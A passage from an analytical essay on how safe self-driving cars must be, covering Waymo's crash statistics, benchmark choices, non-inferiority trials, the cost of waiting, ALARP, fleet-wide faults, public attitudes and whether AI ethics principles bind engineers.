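The machines' own rate is uncertain too. If injuries happen independently, a fleet that has caused 65 in 100 million miles has a long-run rate with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 83. That range includes both 55.6 and 66.7, so chance could account for either a pass or a fail. To bring the top of the range below 66.7, the machines would have to keep up the same rate for about 9 billion miles, even if the careful drivers' rate were known exactly. The first 100 million miles are already enough to show that the machines beat the average of 100.

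Deaths are rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes even more miles. Suppose a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile on average. The chance that it causes none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles to give the same confidence.

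A record of no fatal crashes proves very little when the distance driven is short. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

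Companies therefore tend to report on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure. This is reasonable if a car that avoids minor injuries also avoids deaths, but a fleet could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

### Waymo's driving record

Waymo has the most extensive published record. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only American company that publishes its driverless mileage.

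In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of the company's cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. According to the Department for Transport, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. There were 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and crashes that injured cyclists and those that injured motorcyclists each fell by 82 percent.

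The company has since extended the comparison. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure means about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts about 58. The results for injury crashes vary a good deal by type:

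| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't pass their test because the test requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

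In a post announcing the results, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Nobody can identify those people, because the figure is the number of injury crashes predicted by a statistical benchmark minus the number the cars had. The estimate is based on the assumptions that each crash would have injured one person and that people would otherwise have driven the same distance. Teoh and his colleagues point out that the benefit to a city could shrink or even reverse if robotaxis add to its traffic.

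### How the benchmark affects the result

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is difficult because companies and drivers report crashes differently. American companies must report even very minor incidents to the federal government. Until 2025 they had to report any physical contact, which could include a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Counting every report would therefore make the self-driving cars look much worse than they are.

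Waymo concentrates on injury crashes and raises the human figures to allow for unreported ones. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Both adjustments are sensible, but they strongly affect the benchmark. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the insurance institute, put the human rate there at 1.27. They made no allowance for unreported crashes and counted a wider urban area without weighting it, so the figures measure somewhat different things. Still, the fivefold gap shows how much the baseline depends on researchers' judgment.

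Teoh and his colleagues used a more laborious method. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent qualified, even with the doubtful cases included. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. For injury crashes alone, the rate was 81 percent lower. This is almost the same as Waymo's figure, which is reassuring because the two groups used such different methods.

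Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though on very few miles. Waymo's vehicles had three crashes with cyclists, too few to support a conclusion. That is 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's later figures for cyclists are much more favourable and cover over five times the distance, but no outside group has yet repeated that analysis with an unadjusted benchmark.

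The institute is more independent than Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the descriptions. The study is also a preprint that other researchers have yet to review.

Insurance claims can get around the reporting problem, because people who have lost money have a reason to file them. Luigi Di Lillo and his colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage than among human drivers, and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The bodily injury figure rests on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected at the human rate. Since an insurer usually pays such claims when its customer was at fault, this comparison comes closest to the law commissions' second option. It largely leaves out collisions that the cars made more likely but were not legally to blame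 for.

### Crash types across companies

Other operators' safety is harder to judge because they do not publish their mileage. Jang (2026) included them in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* by comparing the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into types, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes.

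Two types of crash made up a clearly smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers. The share for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was between 23 and 46 percent of the human figure, and the share for single-vehicle crashes was between 19 and 56 percent of it. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers as a whole the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit.

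These results don't show that driverless cars crash less often, because a company whose cars crashed twice as often as people could have the same mix of crashes. They do ease the worry about the taxi that brakes for a plastic bag. If driverless cars often stopped abruptly, drivers would run into them more, and the ratio of 12 to 100 would make them look better than they are. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones. Teoh and his colleagues estimated that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human drivers, although a difference that large could just about be due to chance.

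The language model classified the crash type correctly in about 74 percent of the cases Jang could check. But it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck another vehicle, apparently because it followed the wording of companies describing their own cars. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from separate data on where the vehicles had made contact. The same bias is likely to affect any person or program that relies on the written descriptions.

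Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person who could be hurt. This accounts for roughly 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Whether including empty cars is a flaw depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the city wants fewer injured people, an empty car is an advantage. But the injuries avoided because a car was empty are not evidence of how well it will brake for the man behind the van.

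### What a crash rate misses

Good crash figures from city streets apply only to city streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had reservations because Waymo's cars had travelled only on urban roads the company had mapped beforehand. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, but its safety page still covers only surface streets.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Three had entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Similar incidents in the spring had already led to a pause and a recall, so the company's first corrections had not been enough. Waymo replied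 that the latest construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

That reply is not enough, because crash rates are not the only test. Not having hit a worker yet would not excuse a human driver who kept steering into roadworks. The absence of injuries over so few freeway miles is also weak evidence that the practice is safe, just as 50 million miles without a death is weak evidence about deaths.

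Federal investigators are looking into a similar problem with school buses. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board has an investigation separate from the road-safety regulator's query. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

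These incidents support the British decision to write principles about behaviour. A rule about roadworks or school buses identifies the fault before anyone is hurt, whereas a crash rate may not reveal it for years. The crash rate is still needed, because cars that obeyed every rule might hit people for some reason the rules don't cover.

One company's safety record is also weak evidence about another's. The federal regulator opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it can't judge the Cybercab's safety from Waymo's millions of miles. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so its past record may not reflect how its cars drive now. The newspaper's analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, so an average over several years may understate how well the current cars drive. If an update introduced a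 new fault, the average could overstate it. David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he does not think the current federal data are good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### A test from medicine

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to decide whether a replacement is good enough. They run these trials when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as being cheaper, and they want to know whether patients would lose much by switching.

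An ordinary trial looks for a difference between two treatments. If it finds none, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell. A taxi company could exploit this by running ten driverless cars for a month and announcing that their injury rate did not differ significantly from that of human drivers. Before a non-inferiority trial starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they will accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin, so a lack of evidence counts against it.

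Suppose the imaginary city compares the machines with careful drivers, whose rate is 66.7, and sets a margin of 20 percent. The evidence must then show that the machines' rate is below 80. After 100 million miles and 65 injuries, their rate could be as high as 83, so they narrowly fail. If they drive another 100 million miles with 65 more injuries, the upper limit falls to about 77 and they pass.

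Even then, they have not shown that they do no more harm than careful drivers, because 77 is more than 66.7. Setting a margin means accepting some possible extra harm in return for a benefit. In medicine, the patients who might be worse off often stand to gain from the cheaper or easier treatment. With taxis, the extra risk may fall on pedestrians who never ride in them, so a city that sets a margin owes those pedestrians a reason for it.

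Researchers have already used this method to test AI in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

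The trial's main measure was how many women developed an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and their colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the ordinary group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20 percent, so the top of the interval had to be below 1.20. Because it was, the trial showed that screening with AI was not unacceptably worse by this measure, but it did not show that it was better, since the interval includes ratios above 1. Screening with AI detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, with no more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

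Random assignment avoided most of the problems that arise in comparisons of cars. The two groups of women differed only by chance, and doctors counted cancers the same way in both, so nobody had to adjust for differences in setting or for unreported cases. The taxi company could similarly assign each call at random to a human driver or a machine. Both would then drive the same streets at the same hours, and the baseline would be the company's own drivers. The city would still need a great many journeys to learn anything about serious injuries, and pedestrians, unlike the women in a medical trial, could not refuse to take part.

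In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and for most women the software replaced only the second reader. The trial is good evidence for that arrangement, but a hospital that wanted to remove the first reader as well would need another trial.

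## Whether the no-more-harm standard forbids too much or permits too much

Some critics think the no-more-harm standard forbids too much, because human drivers go on killing people while trials run and a machine may have to go into wide use before it can become good. Others think it permits too much, because human drivers kill so many people that matching them is a low standard.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the worries that the standard permits too much and that it forbids too much. Manufacturers required to make driverless cars "at least as good" as people may make them only that safe. But allowing slightly worse cars onto the road would cause more crashes at first, and the cars might then improve so quickly that they saved more lives in the end.

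### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how delaying the sale of automated cars might affect road deaths. They compared selling the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that the user supplies figures for how fast the cars will spread and improve, since the model doesn't predict either. The user also supplies the growth in traffic, the safety of ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade older automated cars. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

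They ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10 percent safer than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80 percent of all miles | by 2060 | by 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, autonomous cars keep improving and are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035. Over the first 15 years, early release saved more lives "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years or more, waiting never saved more lives than early release.

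A rough calculation suggests that the result comes mostly from the timetable. If the cars' share of traffic rises in a straight line to 80 percent, then in the early scenario it averages 40 percent for 40 years and stays at 80 percent for another ten, which is equivalent to 24 years of all American driving. In the late scenario it averages 40 percent for 30 years, which is equivalent to 12. This two-to-one ratio is close to that between RAND's two estimates of lives saved. The 10 percent advantage at release hardly matters, because few people own the cars at first. If the cars drove a twentieth of all miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, they would save about 200 lives a year.

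If waiting for nearly perfect cars takes five years instead of 20, and people then adopt them as quickly as in the late scenario, the total is again 24 years of driving, so waiting causes almost no extra deaths. The argument for early release therefore depends on the assumption that cars can't become very safe until a great many people use them. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that deaths might be about equal if the cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment, but calls this implausible.

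Events since then give mixed support to that assumption. Consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. Waymo kept its cars in its own fleet, which was open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). Waymo's safety record covers 271 million driverless miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, yet the company calculates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than people do. So a fairly small fleet can become much safer than human drivers, at least on city streets. But progress was slow, since Google started the project in 2009.

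Even if RAND's assumptions are right, the simulation is not an argument against the no-more-harm standard, because cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver already meet it, at least per mile. The simulation is an argument against demanding near perfection, and perhaps against Britain's choice of the careful and competent driver as the baseline. Only the 2016 proposal to release cars that drive worse than people conflicts with the standard.

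Kalra was more cautious than her figures. She thought that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and that the best time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said that this had not influenced the research.)

### Who bears the cost of learning

Koopman and Widen say that releasing a dangerous car so that it can improve transfers risk from future road users to present ones. They also ask how heavily to discount the future benefits, which may never arrive. Uber, for example, sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after its test car killed the woman in Tempe. The buyer may have learned something from her death, but she bore the risk of a programme that Uber later gave up.

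People who die because of a delay have a claim too. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls this claim perhaps the strongest argument against letting ethical research slow the technology down. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, weighs it against a comparison with rushing a new cancer drug through its trial because people will die of cancer in the meantime. He finds both arguments compelling. The comparison understates the pedestrian's complaint, because patients in a drug trial, unlike pedestrians, have agreed to take part.

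*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* holds that the risk a road user faces should depend partly on his vulnerability and on whether he consented. The man behind the van didn't consent. His city council could hold a vote on whether to allow the cars, which would give him a say, but if he voted against them and lost, it would be odd to say he had consented.

Requiring the company to compensate everyone its cars injured, regardless of fault, would help more. The company would then bear much of the cost of its own learning and have a reason to stop if what it learned wasn't worth that cost. This works better for nonfatal injuries than for deaths, because money can't compensate the dead.

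Limiting the size of the trial probably makes the biggest difference. Suppose the cars are twice as deadly per mile as the average American driver, who causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred of them driving 50,000 miles a year each would cause one extra death about every 18 years, while a million driving 12,000 miles a year each would cause about 130 extra deaths a year. So a city could allow a small trial of a promising but imperfect car, compensate anyone the car hurt, and still apply the no-more-harm standard before the company expanded.

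### As low as reasonably practicable

The opposite complaint is that a company can meet the standard and still leave people exposed to dangers it could cheaply remove. British safety law handles such cases differently, by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koopman and Widen call this the main British criterion for acceptable risk, whereas American and European regulators usually ask for an "absence of unreasonable risk".

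The rule's best-known formulation comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave it alone only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company must therefore take a precaution unless *C* > *k* × *B*, where *C* is the precaution's cost, *B* is the value of the harm it would prevent, and *k* is a number greater than 1. British regulators have never fixed a single value for *k*, but they expect it to rise with the risk.

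The value of *k* can determine whether a company must make a safety modification. In its memo about rollover fires, Ford estimated the cost of a modification at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, so the cost was about 2.8 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison, in which *k* is 1, would let a company leave the cars as they were, but it would have to modify them if *k* were 3.

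ALARP compares a design with the safer designs available, while the no-more-harm standard compares it with whatever it replaces. Suppose a fleet seriously injures 65 people a year where human drivers injured 100, and that a $6 million night camera would prevent 20 of the 65 injuries. The fleet meets the no-more-harm standard without the camera. If preventing a serious injury is worth $500,000, the camera's benefit is $10 million, and ALARP requires the company to fit it.

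ALARP can also be the more lenient rule. If a machine's remaining faults were extremely expensive to fix, its risk could be as low as reasonably practicable and still be higher than a human driver's. British safety regulators therefore recognise a level of risk that is intolerable however much it would cost to reduce. The no-more-harm standard could set that limit, and ALARP could require further improvement below it. This would remove the incentive to build cars only as safe as human drivers.

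The combination has two drawbacks. The company knows more than the regulator about what a precaution would cost, and has a reason to exaggerate that cost. Requiring every affordable improvement before release would also bring back the delays that worried Kalra and Groves. For software, a regulator could enforce much of the duty after release, since a company can cheaply copy a fix to every car.

### One fault in every car

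A company can copy a fault just as easily, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same mistake at the same time. Koopman and Widen point out that a fleet sharing one computer driver can learn together, but a defective update could also cause a cluster of serious crashes before anyone reversed it. A power cut that put traffic lights out, or an overloaded mobile network, could disrupt hundreds of cars at once.

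This danger doesn't show up in averages. Suppose a city's human drivers seriously injure about 50 people a year, in separate accidents. A fleet that replaces them injures 30 in a normal year, but each year there is a one-in-fifty chance of a faulty update that injures 1,000 more. The fleet's long-run average is also 50, so it meets the no-more-harm standard. But the chance of going ten years without a faulty update is about 82 percent, and during that time the fleet will seem 40 percent safer than human drivers. The usual confidence interval for a crash rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because it assumes that crashes happen independently.

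A thousand injuries on the same day would do more harm than a thousand spread over time, because the city's hospitals couldn't treat everyone at once and more people would die. The city would probably also order every car off the road, leaving people with no way to get to work. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars after some had driven into standing water. That case was far less serious, but it shows how many vehicles can share a fault.

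A company could send each update to one percent of its cars first. If the fault appeared immediately, it would injure about ten people instead of 1,000. This wouldn't help with a fault that appeared only during a flood or a power cut, so the city should also ask how many people the fleet could injure on its worst day.

### Better-equipped drivers and lost skills

Human driving changes as well. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles with 10 percent fewer deaths than the cars already on the road, entirely because all the automated vehicles have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. In their example, each automated vehicle is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person at the wheel. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the braking system makes up for the harm the computer driver adds.

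Something similar may have happened with a driver-assistance feature that a person had to supervise. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, who estimated that early adopters crashed 11 percent more often with the feature on than with it off. The cars still seemed much safer than the average American car, which lacked comparable safety equipment.

A fairer baseline would be a human driver in an equally well-equipped car, and it would have to be kept up to date. If new equipment made human driving 2 percent safer every year, a machine that was 10 percent safer than human drivers at release and never improved would fall behind within six years.

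Loss of skill has the opposite effect on the baseline. People who seldom drive will probably drive worse, so a machine compared with them will meet the standard more easily each year, even if it never improves. Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall.

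Lost skills also make a replacement hard to reverse. If the taxi company's city discovered a serious fault in the machines after 20 years, it would have to choose between keeping them and relying on unpractised drivers. Passing the no-more-harm test at release does not preserve the option of going back. The city could pay to keep some drivers in practice, as a hospital might have its doctors do some examinations unaided, but it would have to start before it knew whether it would need them.

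### How safe people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. They showed different respondents different levels of traffic risk, recorded how many accepted each, and fitted curves to the answers. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as conventional ones. That would mean cutting worldwide road deaths from 17.4 per 100,000 to between three and five.

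Koopman and Widen report on a survey that distinguished the level of safety people would tolerate from the level they found broadly acceptable, which was about a hundred times as safe as human drivers. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers said their results came from a single survey and were "not conclusive". Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes means its cars are about five and a half times as safe. If that figure is right, they meet the tolerable level for injuries on city streets but fall far short of the broadly acceptable one.

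In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons behind such demands. They suspected that people overrate their own driving and dislike relying on algorithms even when the algorithms are as good as humans. In their first study, they asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11 percent would accept a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The typical respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way the respondent did. Those who rated their own driving most highly tended to demand the most from the cars.

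The scale in that study had no option for rating oneself worse than average, so the second study asked 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them. Respondents again demanded more safety from a self-driving taxi than from a human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety. A few people seemed willing to ride in a self-driving car however dangerous it was.

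The third study, with 1,925 participants, tested whether correcting people's opinion of themselves would change how safe they wanted drivers and self-driving cars to be. Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. Those participants then ranked their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the others ranked theirs, and became less demanding of human drivers. Their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Participants overall wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

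So overconfidence probably isn't the main reason people want self-driving cars to be so safe, even though the two are correlated in the surveys. The respondents were also answering a hypothetical question, as Shariff and colleagues acknowledge, and people often relax after taking a ride.

The British government tried a slower method, in which Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues ran workshops on the "careful and competent" standard because earlier research had shown that people didn't clearly understand it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that participants had time to learn about the subject, discuss trade-offs and hear other people's views before forming their own. This should reveal more than asking people to set a slider on a screen, since someone who asks for a car a hundred times as safe may never have considered the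 consequences of waiting for it.

The government had also asked for written evidence. According to the Department for Transport's summary, several respondents argued that a standard based on the average driver would be unambitious, and that the public expects far more of machines than of people, as it does with trains and aircraft. But 65 of the 80 responses came on behalf of organisations, so they are better evidence of what organisations think the public wants than of what the public actually wants.

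### Whether to correct the demands or respect them

Some of these opinions rest on mistakes. Most drivers can't be safer than three-quarters of drivers. A man who refuses a safer taxi because he wrongly believes he drives better puts himself in more danger, and he would presumably want someone to tell him.

Other preferences, such as "betrayal aversion", aren't factual mistakes. People especially dislike being hurt by something meant to protect them. In experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, described by Shariff and colleagues, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of failing to one with a 1 percent chance of failing and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. If failure and harm are equally bad, they chose nearly twice the risk. A health service that followed this preference would let more people fall ill. But a patient might reasonably mind an injury somebody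 inflicted more than an illness nobody prevented, and the argument for the no-more-harm standard depends on a similar distinction.

One way to tell a bias from a reason is to see whether people still make the demand once they have accurate information. People still demanded very safe cars after the correction in the third study. Shariff and colleagues take this as a sign that the aversion to algorithms is stubborn, but it could also mean that people had other reasons all along, which the surveys didn't cover. Someone who demands more safety from a fleet than from a single driver might be thinking of the faulty update, or of a company that could afford a better camera.

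They asked what people would ride in, which is a different question from what a company may do to others. A passenger who wants a taxi a hundred times as safe can take the bus, so offering him a less safe one doesn't wrong him. The man behind the van has no such choice, so his demands matter more in setting the standard, though they still aren't decisive. If he insists on a hundredfold improvement, he also owes a reason to the people who will die in the meantime and whom a fivefold improvement would have saved.

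## Whether a design principle can bind the people who build

Suppose the city, the taxi company and pedestrians all agree on how safe the company's cars should be. One of the company's engineers may still ask why she has to follow that standard when her manager wants her to skip the night-time tests and launch in spring. If the standard binds her, she has a duty to follow it even when doing so is difficult or unwelcome.

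### Four sources of duty

She could have such a duty for any of four reasons:

- Morality: she owes care to the people her work could hurt, whether or not she ever agreed to.
- Professional rules: she belongs to a body that requires it of its members and can discipline them.
- A promise: she or her company has undertaken to do it, and other people are relying on that.
- Law: the state requires it and can punish her or the company for disobeying.

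Moral duties apply to everyone but often go unenforced. Promises bind only the people who make them, and laws apply only within their jurisdiction. An engineer can escape a professional association's rules by resigning, and may not lose much if it expels her. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that expulsion is the heaviest formal penalty available to the two largest computing bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE. Since few countries require software engineers to hold a licence, an expelled member can usually keep working.

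In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) complained that the British research councils' principles of robotics mix legal obligations with ethical demands. For example, one principle says that people should design robots to comply with existing law "as far as is practicable", but a company cannot defend itself in court by saying that it obeyed the law as far as was practicable. Müller thought that readers might therefore treat a rule as optional when they already risk punishment for breaking it, and that the drafters missed the chance to ask for more than the law does.

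Duties also differ in how easily other reasons can override them. An absolute duty holds whatever the consequences, but most duties are weaker. The philosopher W.D. Ross argued in 1930 that a person who has promised to meet a friend may break that promise in order to help the victims of an accident, though he still owes the friend something, such as an explanation.

The no-more-harm standard is weaker than an absolute duty, because it allows extra harm when something outweighs that harm. It can still bind an engineer, because launching a taxi service a few months earlier doesn't outweigh extra injuries. The duty never to falsify a safety test is a better candidate for an absolute duty, since it is hard to think of a benefit that a company could honestly claim for falsifying one.

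### Too vague to guide a choice

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, according to Mittelstadt. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared documents of this kind and found that most converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But they differed substantially on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

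Mittelstadt thinks people can agree on the principles only because the wording is so abstract. A bank might call its lending fair if it approves the same share of black and white applicants, or if it approves everyone above a certain income. If incomes differ between the two groups, it often can't do both. Agreeing that lending should be fair doesn't settle which the bank should choose, and someone can accept the principle without accepting the bank's interpretation of it. So each step from the principle to a working rule needs its own justification.

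Doctors also work from abstract principles, such as avoiding harm, but Mittelstadt argues that they have four things AI developers lack. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health. Their profession has a long history, including terrible failures that led to new rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947. They have ethics committees and precedents for applying principles to cases, and the law can hold them to account. The taxi company's engineer has to consider passengers, pedestrians, a manager and shareholders, who want different things, and none of them has the priority that a patient has for a doctor.

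Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, finds a similar problem with the word "safety" in the British robotics principles. She imagines a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink and never spills or scalds anyone. Because the patients drink more, some wet the bed, and staff fit them with catheters that can leave them permanently incontinent. Others fall on the way to the toilet. Whether the robot is safe depends on whether its job was to deliver water or to help look after the patients.

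Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, doubted that one set of rules could suit domestic, medical and military robots under every legal system, and couldn't see how the rules applied to a bionic limb that makes a healthy person stronger. *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* adds that the principles don't clearly define a robot, which makes them less useful as a guide to conduct.

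One reply is that a vague rule can still settle clear cases. Courts have applied the duty to take reasonable care for generations without a complete definition of "reasonable". An engineer who has never tested her braking software in the dark can also tell, without that definition, that she hasn't taken reasonable care.

A vague principle can also be a starting point for a precise one. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are often vague, but proposes that a company audit each system internally against its own declared principles before release. The auditors would ask how the system might fail to meet each principle. If the taxi company has declared that its cars will do no more harm than human drivers, the auditors could ask which human drivers it means and what evidence it has about harm to pedestrians.

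If the company answers those questions after seeing the results, it can choose the answers that favor it. For example, if its cars cause fewer injuries per mile but more in total, it can claim it meant injuries per mile all along. Medical researchers deal with this by fixing their margin before a trial starts, and a taxi company could do the same. Vagueness is therefore a serious objection to a principle if each company interprets it as it goes along, but a much weaker one if somebody fixes the interpretation in advance.

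### Nobody gave the drafters authority

It matters who sets the principles, and the academics and industry figures who drafted the British ones had no mandate to govern anyone. Bryson, one of the drafters, recalls that nobody had asked the meeting for a document, and that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The research council behind the meeting feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Bryson describes the principles as guidelines agreed by a substantial but "perhaps arbitrary fraction" of the people they affect.

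In 2016 a British society for AI research held a workshop to reconsider the 2010 principles of robotics. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that the participants voted on 14 changes and reflections and adopted nine. They agreed unanimously that any revision should be thorough and inclusive. According to Grodzinsky and colleagues, no organisation owns the Rules, the other set of principles from 2010, and anyone may sign them, including ordinary computer users. Signing gives people a reason to keep the Rules, but it gives none to the taxi company, which hasn't signed.

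Someone can point out a moral duty without having any authority. If a passer-by warns a builder that his scaffolding is about to fall on a playground, he can't dismiss the warning because she has no authority over him. He has a duty to secure the scaffolding because it endangers the children, and he would have that duty even if she had said nothing. An engineer's duty to take care likewise depends on the people her cars could hit, and she can assess the argument for it without knowing who wrote it.

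This reply covers only what the argument establishes. Good reasons can show that a company must not make pedestrians' lives much more dangerous, but they don't show that the margin should be 20 percent instead of 10. When several answers are reasonable but everyone needs the same one, somebody has to choose, and the people who will bear the risk can fairly object if a group of roboticists chooses for them.

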